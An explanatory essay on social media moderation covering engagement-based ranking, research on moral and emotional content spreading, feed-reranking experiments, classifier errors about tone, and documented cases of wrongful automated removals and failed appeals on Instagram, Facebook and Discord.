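Posts that make people angry, frightened or delighted tend to spread further than others, so many people have probably seen them before they are removed. A count of removals doesn't measure how many people saw the posts first. The wording of these posts can also cause moderation software to misclassify them. People often call such content "sticky", a word with two different uses in this field.

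### Sticky posts and sticky associations

People usually call a post sticky when it holds attention, gets shared and stays in memory. The cultural theorist Sara Ahmed uses the term differently in *Affective Economies* (2004), to describe how a feeling attaches to a word or a group of people through repetition.

One of Ahmed's examples comes from speeches in the spring of 2000 by William Hague, then leader of Britain's Conservative Party. Hague used words such as "flood" and "swamped" about asylum seekers, which bring to mind dirt, sewage and a loss of control. At about the same time, he complained, without mentioning asylum seekers, that the law gave more weight to criminals' rights than to those of burglary victims. Ahmed argues that the two messages stuck together because they circulated together, so that the asylum seeker came to seem like a burglar, someone who takes what isn't his. In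 her account, the feeling builds up as words pass between people, rather than being contained in the speaker or the word.

If Ahmed is right, a moderator who judges one post at a time will miss much of this, because no single post contains the association. Banning particular words wouldn't help much either. When critics objected to "swamped", Home Secretary David Blunkett changed it to "overwhelmed", which Ahmed thinks leaves much the same impression. Her evidence is a close reading of speeches and websites, and she didn't measure what listeners felt.

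Associations of this kind need repetition, and on a large platform software has a lot of influence over what people see repeatedly.

### How ranking rewards a reaction

A social media feed has far more posts available than anyone will read, so software puts them in order. It estimates how likely a user is to react to each post in various ways, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results:

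score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(reshare) + …

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, including whether someone would stay on a tweet for at least two minutes.

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A photograph of a garden gets likes from 5% of viewers and replies from 0.5%, so it scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. A sneering post about people with untidy gardens gets likes from 2% and replies from 3%, so it scores 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.32. The post ranks above the photograph even if every reply is an objection.

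Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg (2018), wrote in *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* that people engage more with a post as it gets closer to what the rules forbid, wherever the company draws the line. In a passage that the blog Fulcra reproduces, he added that this happens even when people say afterwards that they don't like the post.

If engagement rises with how provocative a post is, the allowed posts closest to a platform's limit will get the most engagement, wherever that limit is set. Banning the most provocative posts therefore makes the next most provocative ones the most rewarding to write. Facebook (2018) said on a press call that it was working to reduce the spread of borderline posts for this reason. The claim that engagement rises this way rests on the company's own research, so outsiders can't check how steep the rise is or which topics it covers.

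In January 2025, Meta dropped some of its restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender (Hendrix, 2025). Zuckerberg claimed in 2018 that engagement rises as posts get closer to the line of what is permitted. If he is right, the most engaging permitted posts on those topics should now be harsher than before, though the rise in engagement may not be the same for every topic.

Milli and colleagues measured how engagement ranking changed real feeds. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order. The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the newest tweets, in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

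| Users' rating | Algorithm's tweets compared with newest |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Both lists came from the same user at the same moment, so the user's choice of accounts to follow can't explain the difference. The algorithm picked angrier political tweets than the user would have seen based on that choice alone, and users wanted them less.

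Ranking by what people say they want has a drawback, though. When the researchers built a list from the tweets each user had rated most highly, it contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because users had rejected tweets from the other political side and attacks on their own. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A version that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets did better on both counts. These lists drew on only about 20 tweets per person, and a platform choosing from thousands might find more civil posts from the other side.

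### Do moral and emotional words make posts spread?

*The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* describes a common explanation for why moral and emotional posts spread. In this account, people share such posts to reinforce their group's identity, the posts attract attention, and likes and algorithms amplify both tendencies.

The best-known evidence that emotional content spreads comes from William Brady and four colleagues, who in 2017 counted "moral-emotional" words in tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. These words carry both a moral judgement and a feeling, such as "kill", "protest" and "compassion". Each additional word was associated with about 20% more retweets. The increases compound, so a tweet with three such words would get about 73% more retweets than a similar tweet with none. Brady's group called this moral contagion.

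Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced the link between moral-emotional words and more retweets in the original 313,002 tweets, but found it in only two of six other collections. In tweets about #MeToo, each moral-emotional word went with 9% fewer retweets. Only the two collections that showed the link had enough data to adjust for factors such as the author's number of followers. After that adjustment, the link disappeared in the tweets about COVID-19 but remained in those about the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 US election.

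The same researchers then counted how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each tweet. Tweets with more of these letters got more retweets in four of the six collections. In five, the letters predicted retweets better than moral-emotional words did on their own. The letters have no plausible effect on retweeting, but in a very large collection even a slight accidental association can be statistically significant. Longer tweets also contain more of every letter, which may explain some of the association.

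Brady, Rathje and colleagues then repeated Brady's study with a plan registered in advance. *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (2025) reports 15% more retweets per moral-emotional word in 849,266 tweets, and an average of 12% across 27 studies from five laboratories, with a plausible range of 6% to 19%. FORRT's *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, a replication record for the 2017 paper, gives the average as 13%. A positive average over that many studies is hard to dismiss as an accident like the one with the letters. It still doesn't show that the words cause the sharing, because people who write about politics in moral terms may have followers who retweet more anyway.

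The estimates also depend on how researchers identify moral language. According to Burton and colleagues, the 2017 word lists recognised moral expression well in #MeToo tweets, with a ROC AUC of 0.83, but scored 0.52 on a collection of hate speech, barely better than guessing. A language model should do better. *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025) used one on nine collections and found a significant effect in seven, often several times larger than with word lists.

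There is some reason to doubt that jump in size. The model agreed with human labels on 72% of test tweets, compared with 68% to 70% for the word lists. That is a small improvement to produce such a large change. Five of the nine word-list figures are also identical to Burton's results for moral-emotional words, but Cheng and colleagues describe their own figures as effects of moral content after adjusting for moral-emotional language. The comparison may therefore mix two different effects. The project is still in progress.

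Emotions other than anger also spread. In 243,567 tweets about COVID-19 science, *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* found that joyful tweets got 25.6% more retweets than tweets with no particular emotion. For tweets about the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, *Negativity Spreads More than Positivity on Twitter* found that negative wording, but not positive wording, predicted retweets. People may share whichever emotion fits the event.

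People may also learn to write this way. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) followed 7,331 Twitter users and ran two experiments with 240 people. They found that people who received approval for expressing outrage became more likely to express it again.

### What happens when researchers change the feed

Experiments can separate the effect of a post from the effect of who wrote it and who chose to follow the author. Researchers no longer need a platform's permission to run these experiments, because volunteers can install a browser extension that rearranges their feeds.

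For six weeks, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, 2025) hid from a randomly chosen group of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube users any post, comment or reply that a toxicity classifier scored above 0.3. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024) moved hostile political posts up or down in X feeds for a week before the 2024 US election. Stray, Baker and colleagues (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026) compared five alternative rankings with the normal feed on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. Some rankings favoured constructive posts, and others added reliable news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

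| Experiment | People | Effect on attitudes or behaviour | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | 742 | Users' own posts and comments became 25% to 30% less toxic on Twitter and Facebook | 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (9%) |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | With fewer hostile posts, feelings towards the other party were 2.1 points warmer out of 100; with more, 2.5 points colder | No significant change |
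| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | The gap between feelings towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 points out of 100 | Per day, 0.37 fewer minutes on Facebook, 0.2 fewer on Reddit, 0.32 more on X |

These results show that hostile posts change how people feel about a group, and that reducing the amount of toxic text people see makes them write less of it. Of the three experiments, Piccardi's comes closest to testing Ahmed's idea, although it measured feelings about a party, not the emotional charge of particular words.

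The effects on attitudes are small and may fade. In Piccardi's experiment, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about five points less anger while scrolling, but a survey afterwards found no significant difference in emotions. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which showed posts in chronological order or reduced posts from like-minded sources, found no effect on polarisation. Stray and colleagues make a plausible but untested argument that their effects would be larger if a platform made the change for everyone, since their extension didn't work on phones and creators had no reason to adapt.

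The evidence that outrage increases engagement is mixed. Hiding toxic text reduced engagement, and people spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, so a platform that hides toxic text when its competitors don't may lose some of its users' time to them. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. But some participants seemed to want more money to read further hateful posts, which suggests they clicked on things they disliked.

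Piccardi and colleagues, by contrast, found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones. They first reported no significant change in use when they rearranged the feed. According to ScienceBlog, in the version later published in *Science*, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts overall, but engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see. In Stray's experiment, people spent more time on X with the alternative rankings, so X's own ranking did not maximize time spent there.

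In an experiment with 5 million users of a video platform in India, Kalra (2024) replaced the personalised feed of a randomly selected group with randomly chosen posts. The group's exposure to toxic posts about minorities fell by 27%, and its use of the platform fell by 35%. Most of the drop in use probably happened because the feed no longer matched people's interests, so the result is weak evidence of how much removing toxic posts alone would reduce use.

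### Removal after the audience has left

The browser extensions changed feeds before people read them, whereas moderators often remove a post after people have seen it. Where a feed favours recent posts, much of a post's audience arrives early. For example, if a post's remaining engagement halves every six hours, removing it after *t* hours prevents 2^(−*t*/6) of its total engagement.

| Time of removal | Engagement prevented |
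|---|---|
| 1 hour | 89% |
| 6 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 6% |
| 48 hours | 0.4% |

The six-hour figure is invented, and a video that people find through search could keep getting views for much longer. But for posts that fade this fast, a platform could remove every violation within two days, make no mistakes, and still prevent very little of the harm. Even then, removal would keep people from finding the post later and would penalize its author.

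In its *Nov 13 Press Call Transcript* (2019), Facebook claimed that it removed much of its worst content before anyone saw it, including terrorist content and child exploitation images, which software can often recognise at upload by matching files. Posts that depend more on context went through a slower process. On the 2018 call, Facebook said that its systems generally flagged hate speech and bullying for people to review. In 2025, people still made most of its removal decisions about bullying in the EU. The posts that are hardest to judge may therefore stay up longest while moderators decide.

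Deciding faster also means deciding with less context. When a post goes up, there are no replies yet that show how people took it or in which the author explains it. A moderator or language model that decides within five minutes has almost no thread to read.

Delay also hurts people whose posts the platform removed by mistake. If someone announces a vigil for that evening and wins an appeal two days later, the post returns after the vigil is over. Temporarily showing a doubtful post to fewer people would limit the damage from both leaving up a harmful post and removing an acceptable one. But the author may not notice the restriction and so may never appeal, and the platform would still rely on a software score in the first hour.

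### When software mistakes tone for harm

Some of those scores mostly measure how a post sounds. The classifier in the experiment on toxic text predicts what share of readers would call a comment rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and somewhat likely to make someone leave a discussion. Suppose a shop assistant writes that a customer called her a slur and that her manager, "the coward", laughed. Her post is rude about two people and may make some readers want to leave, so it fits the definition of toxic even though she suffered the abuse.

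Researchers found a similar problem in real posts from a social network for neighbourhoods. Five widely used moderation algorithms, including language models that were recent at the time, disproportionately flagged posts in which people described their own experiences of racism, and so did human users. In a follow-up experiment, just seeing such posts suppressed negatively affected Black Americans. When the researchers reworded the platform's guidelines, people across the political spectrum flagged fewer of these posts.

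The field study shows that these disclosures attracted more flags, but not that their tone was the reason. The disclosures also name races and sometimes quote abuse, which can mislead software. Researchers could isolate the effect of tone by writing each account twice, once calmly and once angrily, with the same facts. The guidelines experiment is encouraging, but it only showed a change in people's behavior. A platform that uses an LLM for moderation could put the new wording in its prompt and check whether the model also flags fewer accounts of racism without missing more racist abuse.

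People aren't a reliable standard for tone either. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when they wrote their posts, and found that readers overestimated their outrage. If annotators make the same mistake, a classifier trained on their labels will overestimate outrage too.

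Contempt can sound calm or even affectionate. Ahmed's essay opens with a text from the website of the Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group. The text describes members' loathing of mixed-race couples and immigrants as love for their own people. Tools that look for rudeness do badly on hostile statements without insults. Perspective, for example, missed three-quarters of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen.

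The same confusion could affect attempts to improve feeds. One of the rankings in Stray's experiment raised posts that Perspective scored highly for qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and lowered those it scored highly for insults, identity attacks, alienation or moral outrage. This ranking reduced polarisation, but it might also have lowered the shop assistant's post for expressing moral outrage, which is a reasonable response to what happened to her. Piccardi's criteria avoid some of this difficulty because they include support for partisan violence and undemocratic practices, which depend more on what a post expresses than on how angry it sounds. A language model can apply these criteria.

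Models have improved a great deal since the tests on the neighbourhood network, and a current one might easily recognise the shop assistant as the victim. But her neighbours could still report her post. If the platform automatically hides posts after enough reports, she could lose her audience before the better model or a person reviews what she wrote.

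## Cases of wrongful removal and failed appeal

The shop assistant who lost her audience is an invented example, but the Oversight Board, journalists and the companies have documented real cases in enough detail to show what the software reacted to, what the platform told the user and who corrected the mistake.

Mistakes become public when a newspaper, a court or the Board takes them up. None of these chooses cases at random, so the cases below can't show how common such mistakes are. Most of the people in them got their posts or accounts back, which is probably unusual.

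### Breast cancer images on Instagram

In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink picture for Pink October, a breast cancer awareness campaign. The picture combined eight photographs of symptoms with short labels such as "ripples" and "wounds". Five of the photographs showed uncovered nipples, and a classifier trained to detect nudity removed the post without human involvement.

The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* explains that the words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top left of the picture, but Facebook's systems failed to recognise them. The company's rules expressly allowed uncovered nipples in posts about breast cancer, so the words gave the software the context it needed. A current model that reads text in images would probably have judged the post correctly.

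The explanation was also misleading. Instagram told the user that the post broke its Community Guidelines, which allowed photographs of mastectomy scars and breastfeeding but didn't mention breast cancer awareness. The exception for breast cancer awareness was in Facebook's Community Standards, which took precedence on Instagram, though the company hadn't told users this. Anyone who looked up the rule cited in the notice would have concluded that the removal was correct.

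The user appealed without success. Facebook discovered its mistake only after the Board chose the case, and restored the post in early December, more than a month after Pink October ended. It then asked the Board to drop the case, arguing that nothing was left to dispute, but the Board refused.

Facebook also argued that it didn't matter whether software or a person had removed the post. That may be true for one user, but a classifier that misses a Portuguese heading will probably miss it on other posters in the same campaign. Figures from Meta, as the company is now called, give some idea of the scale. Instagram improved its detection of text about breast cancer in July 2021. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, this sent human reviewers an extra 2,500 posts in 30 days of early 2023 that the software would previously have removed. That is about 80 posts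 a day under one exception to one rule, although the reviewers may have removed some of them.

The improvement didn't solve the problem. In May 2025, the Oversight Board (2025) published a decision about 15 more people whose breast cancer posts Meta had removed. Meta accepted in *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) that these removals were mistakes. Some of the posts showed mastectomy scars, which Instagram's guidelines already allowed in 2020.

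The Oversight Board recommended in its original decision that people be able to appeal to a human reviewer when software removes a post for nudity. Meta assessed whether this was feasible and declined, according to the Board's *Breast Self Exam* (2024).

### A cartoon on the wrong list

In September 2020, during protests in Colombia over a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the crest of the national police, but showed three officers beating someone on the ground, with the motto "Baton and Kick". Facebook removed it 16 months later, when it had three views and nobody had reported it.

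The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains that a human reviewer mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank of hashes of forbidden images relating to criminal organisations. Facebook's software then removed copies that matched the bank, without trying to work out what the cartoon meant. Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters such a bank, so either two people made the same mistake or the safeguard didn't work.

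When the user appealed, Meta kept the cartoon down but cited its rule on inciting violence instead of its rule on dangerous organisations. It later admitted that both decisions were wrong. But users won 210 of their 215 appeals against removals of the cartoon, so reviewers nearly always recognised it as harmless when they looked at it.

Each successful appeal restored one copy but left the image in the bank, so the software could go on removing other copies. The appeals alerted Meta's engineers, but the image was still in the bank a month later, when the Board raised the case. Meta reversed the remaining removals and the penalties that came with them only after the Board did so.

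Meta barred the Board from publishing the total number of removals. In 2020, YouTube's creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals. At that rate, 215 appeals would mean more than 7,000 removals. The real figure could be very different, because people may appeal more or less often over a political cartoon than over a video.

Douek and Klonick could each use this case in their argument. As Douek would expect, 210 successful appeals did not fix the system that was making the mistakes. But the fix came from a close study of one post, which supports Klonick's side.

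The Oversight Board recommended that Meta recheck any banked image with a high rate of successful appeals, limit how long the recheck takes, and publish error rates for its banks. In its response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta described early tests of a "hygiene sweep", which would use appeals to find the causes of wrongful removals.

### Chessboards on Discord

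Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, compares uploaded images with known illegal material, including child sexual abuse images. From May 2026, its software also flagged harmless pictures that contained grids, such as chessboards, spreadsheets and Minecraft inventory screens. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) describes a user who posted a Minecraft screenshot and said that Discord had permanently suspended their account for child sexual abuse material.

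Software that looks for similar images will always produce some false matches, so Discord intended each match to pause the upload until someone on its safety team had checked the picture. *Discord出大包...AI誤判近萬人被封鎖 傳Minecraft截圖也不行* (楊, 2026) describes two bugs that defeated this plan. One banned the account immediately, and the other kept the ban in place even after a reviewer had cleared the image.

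Critics of automated moderation often ask for human review, but in this case reviewers could reach the right decision about a picture and the user would still be banned. A platform that adds human review also needs to check that the reviewers' decisions take effect.

Discord counted about 8,200 mistaken bans, according to *A Bug In Discord's Safety Systems Incorrectly Banned Accounts Since May* (Washenko, 2026). 楊 reports that about 200 more followed on a single weekend in early July, when the problem was attracting attention on X. Discord then restored all the accounts, so someone banned in May may have waited about two months to get their account back.

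Context, in the sense of thread, speaker or community, had nothing to do with the case, because a chessboard isn't an abuse image in any community. The case is still often described as a failure of AI to understand content.

### The Facebook and Instagram bans

*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a July 2026 New York Times article on people who had lost accounts on Facebook and Instagram. One of them was Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with her husband and had nearly a million followers. In March, Meta notified her that it had marked her accounts for deletion, saying she had broken its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal. It told her that it would delete all her information and added, "You cannot request another review of this decision."

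The Hansons run their business from Portugal, so they could still have taken the dispute to an outside body under the Digital Services Act, although such bodies rarely get to see the content of a suspended account.

The Times also reported on Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years. Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. She said that everything she posted was suitable for families. She sent Meta her identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but these efforts failed until the newspaper intervened.

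If the hackers posted illegal images, the software may have identified the images correctly but attributed them to the wrong person. A better image classifier wouldn't fix that. The missing context was who controlled the account, and a platform has some evidence of this. In its March announcement about AI enforcement, Meta described a system that had recognised a takeover from a login in a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. The same check before a permanent ban might have protected Rodney. It would also give offenders a reason to falsely claim they had been hacked, so the platform would have to rely on its own records as well as users' claims.

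Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that the company's new tools made fewer mistakes than human staff, and that its older tools had banned all five accounts the Times had raised. If the older tools were responsible, these cases are not evidence against the language models that Meta is now introducing. But his reply addresses only the bans, and the Hansons and Rodney also complained about what happened afterwards. Better detection would reduce the number of people who need to appeal, but it would not help those who still do.

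More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have a person review appeals. The number of signatures doesn't show how many bans were wrong, because anyone can sign, including people who deserved their bans or were never banned.

### Who decides an appeal

Meta's public statements differ slightly on the role of people in appeals. In a 2026 statement, Meta promised that people would make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. In its March announcement, it wrote that people would "continue to play a key role" in such decisions, which could mean writing a model's instructions and checking a sample of its answers without seeing a given appeal.

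Many users believe that nobody looked at their appeals. When the Oversight Board reviewed a permanent account ban for the first time, it received more than 750 public comments that met its terms. Many came from people who had lost accounts and didn't understand why, or thought the reason was wrong. Some wrote that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material, and others that strangers had broken into their accounts. People also complained that Meta had refused their appeals within moments.

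A refusal within seconds is good evidence that nobody studied the account, because a person could hardly read the appeal in that time, but it doesn't prove that the ban was wrong. The Board called these reports "anecdotal" and had no way to check them against Meta's records. Some of the appeals may predate Meta's promise. The Hansons' refusal took a week, which doesn't show whether a person made it, and users can't find out unless the platform tells them.

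In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (June 2026), the Oversight Board agreed with Meta's decision to disable an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. The account holder had posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face, and Meta hadn't reviewed either threat promptly. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, who passed the matter on twice. After the first complaint, Meta removed a different post, which contained a sexual insult. It identified the threats and banned the account only after the second complaint.

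The journalist and Rodney, who was on the other side of a ban, both tried to reach Meta employees personally because the normal channels had failed. The journalist had the right contacts, but the Board pointed out that someone without them would have had no recourse.

The Board also found that Meta's published rules contradicted each other. Meta told users on one page that they might be unable to create content for 30 days after five strikes (penalty points for violations), and on another that the number was ten. Meta also hadn't published all the penalties it uses on Instagram. It told the Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for violations, and that the only restriction it places on an account before disabling it is to block live broadcasts. Many people never broadcast live, so the first penalty they notice could be losing their account.

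Because this was a pilot, the Board issued principles for the whole industry and no formal recommendations. The main ones for people who lose their accounts are:

- Reasons: the platform should tell users which rule they broke, what the penalty is and how to appeal, in a language they understand. They should still have access to this information after a permanent ban.
- Automation: the platform should disclose what part software played in reviewing the content and in imposing the penalty.
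- Appeals: users should be able to explain their side in writing. The platform should not put the same case through the same automated process again, and it should prioritise human review in "edge cases".

In 2021, the Board asked for human appeals against all automated nudity removals. Its 2026 wording on human review is narrower and leaves room for better AI in appeals. A language model that receives the user's written explanation, which the first system didn't have, could correct many mistakes. But it is difficult to decide what counts as an edge case. If software sends people only its low-confidence cases, they won't review its high-confidence mistakes, which may include a strong match between a Minecraft screenshot and an abuse image. Platforms could reduce this risk by having people review every permanent ban for a single offence, where a mistake harms the user most.

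The Board's current charter gives it no authority to hear appeals from people who wrote to it about their own bans. This case reached the Board only because Meta referred it.

### Suspensions during the 2026 elections

On 17 October 2026, Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, a coalition that organises protests against President Trump, during a national day of action. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* that the account disappeared for about 90 minutes at the height of the events. Administrators could not access it for several hours.

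Meta first blamed the No Kings Instagram suspension on unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it said instead that its security systems had detected a tool using Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to read profiles, posts and hashtags. The tool read them about four times as fast as a person would, according to The News International's *Meta denies suspending 'No Kings' Instagram account* (2026). *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension* (Torff, 2026) quotes Meta's apology, in which its spokesman said the requests "resembled automated bot traffic".

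On that explanation, the software reacted to the speed and pattern of requests, not to anyone's words. It correctly detected that a machine was making the requests, but wrongly treated this as a reason to take a protest group offline. As more people use AI agents to run their accounts, speed alone will become a less reliable sign of an attack.

Ten days later, Instagram suspended a page belonging to Angie Nixon, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Florida, while her campaign was posting from a rally. Carbonaro (2026), in *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally*, reports Instagram's explanation that "your account, or activity on it" broke the rules on account integrity. That wording could refer to a post, a login or the page's setup, so the campaign could hardly know what to contest. Instagram gave Nixon until April 2027 to appeal, more than five months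 after the election, but the page was back by the next morning.

Cases like these easily lead to suspicions of political bias, and settling them requires comparing how the platform treated similar accounts on both sides. Brazil's electoral court asked for something close to this in October, after President Lula's campaign complained that Meta was restricting his posts and favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Wallace reports that the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally and later gave it 24 hours to prove that it had restricted neither.

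Meta denied unequal treatment and blamed technical errors. The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with Bolsonaro's. Prosecutors told the court that the errors differed between candidates, which in their view weakened Meta's explanation. Bolsonaro's campaign then complained of unfair treatment too. As of early November, the court had not decided whether to fine the company.

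Meta also told the court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Fast human review is therefore possible when a court is watching and the number of accounts is small, though Meta may not be able to afford it for everyone.

### What Meta's employees describe

In November 2026, Meta employees told The Guardian that replacing human moderators with AI was causing many mistakes. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes one who called the result "really a mess". That employee had tried to contact some teams and learned that they no longer existed. Some of the remaining teams had lost half their staff. Employees said that the AI systems handled nuance poorly, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts that should have stayed up.

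One employee said that even people who know someone at Meta now find it very difficult to reach anyone who can help. If so, the unofficial route the journalist used is also becoming harder to use.

Meta rejected the criticism. It repeated that its newer systems make fewer mistakes than people on average, and said that the same rules apply to everyone and that users can appeal. The employees and the company could both be right, since the systems could do well on average but poorly on difficult cases. Employees can see faults that outsiders can't, but those who talk to reporters after layoffs are probably not typical, and each may have seen only their own part of the operation.

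### Separating the causes

News coverage tends to describe all these cases as failures of AI, but a stronger model would not have prevented all of them.

| Case | What the software acted on | Cause of the mistake | Would a stronger model have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer images | Uncovered nipples | Software missed the heading in the picture | Probably |
| Colombian cartoon | A match with a banked image | Reviewers banked a harmless image | Only if it checked matches before removal |
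| Discord grids | Resemblance to illegal images | False matches, followed by two bugs | It might have dismissed the matches, but not fixed the bugs |
| JuneteenthNY | Probably the hackers' activity | Hackers controlled the accounts | Only with evidence of the takeover |
| No Kings | Very fast requests | Security software treated an AI tool as an attack | Perhaps, if it knew who was using the tool |

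The table omits the Hansons' case because nobody outside Meta knows what its software reacted to. It also omits unclear rules because they didn't cause any of these removals, though they made the one in Brazil harder to contest.

Only the breast cancer case is clearly an error about what a post meant, so these cases are weaker evidence than they seem for the claim that software misjudges posts whose harm depends on context. The controlled tests are a better guide to whether it does. The cases are stronger evidence about appeals, since users in Brazil and Colombia lost appeals in Meta's own process, although Meta later agreed that they were right.

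Collecting more cases wouldn't show how often wrongful removals happen. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). That is about six times as many per month. Meta may have banned many more accounts, or more people may have heard of the group and contacted it. The count also doesn't separate wrongful takedowns from justified ones.

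Discord could give a figure because it could search its records for everyone the bugs affected. Meta could do the same for account bans. The Board wants platforms to publish how many accounts they disable under each rule, but its list leaves out appeals. To judge Meta's promise about human decisions, outsiders would also need to know how many people appealed, how many of those appeals a person decided, and how many succeeded.

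## What members and moderators say about decisions they cannot understand

Camille Hanson could take the loss of her accounts to a newspaper, but most people who lose a post have nobody to investigate for them and must work out what happened themselves. Critics of automated moderation argue that trust breaks down at this point. A tool removes a post, and the author gets no notice or only a generic one. The author guesses at a motive, often blames a human moderator, and then argues, leaves or looks for a way round the filter.

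Any of these steps can fail. The author may never notice the removal, may guess the reason correctly, or may not care. Logs record the decision but not how the author interpreted it, so researchers have to ask people.

### Asking people hours after they lost a post

In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users about a post of theirs that had just been removed. A script repeatedly picked a random subreddit and took its newest post if it was less than 12 hours old, until it had 10,000 posts. Three hours later, the script checked which posts had been removed and sent the users who had written them a private message with links to the post and the questionnaire. The researchers repeated this process for seven days.

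At the time, neither Reddit nor most of its communities automatically told authors when their posts were removed. Authors could still see a removed post on their own profile page, so the main sign of removal was its absence from the community's page. Of the 907 respondents, 379 (42%) first learned of the removal from the researchers' message. Only 360 (40%) said the moderators had given them an explanation.

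The researchers also sorted 849 written comments about the removals into themes. Some comments fit more than one.

| Theme | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Didn't know why the post had gone | 37% |
| Frustration at the removal | 29% |
| Moderation was unjust | 29% |
| Accepted the removal as appropriate | 18% |
| Poor or missing communication | 16% |
| Indifference | 12% |
| Problems with automated tools | 4% |

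The survey asked people how they felt, so those who wrote that they didn't know the reason did so unprompted. The true share of confused authors may therefore be higher than 37%. Few people complained about automated tools, but authors who had never heard of a filter couldn't have blamed it. One respondent who complained about bots wrote that "sometimes there is no human to see why it was removed".

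Fewer than one in twelve of the people contacted for the survey replied, and 81% of respondents were men. People with a grievance presumably had more reason to answer than spammers did. The survey also left out everyone whose posts had stayed up. Those members may be happy with moderators who remove a lot and explain little, so the results don't measure how much the whole community trusts its moderators.

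### What went with calling a removal fair

About 60% of respondents disagreed that the removal was fair, and 24% agreed. The researchers looked for factors associated with these ratings, adjusting for age, education, gender and activity on Reddit. In the table, a coefficient of 0.33 means that fairness ratings were about a third of a standard deviation higher for each one-standard-deviation increase in the factor. The coefficients come from several models, some covering only part of the sample, so small differences between them mean little.

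| Factor | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Received an explanation | 0.38 |
| Had expected the removal | 0.33 |
| Had noticed the removal before the survey | 0.27 |
| Explanation contained new information | 0.20 |
| Found the community's rules clear | 0.17 |
| Spent longer writing the post | −0.12 |
| Had read the rules before posting | −0.31 |

People who had read the rules were less likely to call the removal fair. This result appears in the paper's regression table and discussion, but the abstract states the opposite. People who read the rules may have thought they had followed them, while people who skipped them may have found it easier to admit a mistake. Causation could also run the other way, since people who feel wronged may be more inclined to claim they had read the rules.

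The coefficient for receiving an explanation matters most for the claim about trust, and it has the sign critics would expect. But moderators may find it easiest to explain the removals that are easiest to accept, such as those for a wrong title format. Communities that explain removals may also treat their members better in other ways.

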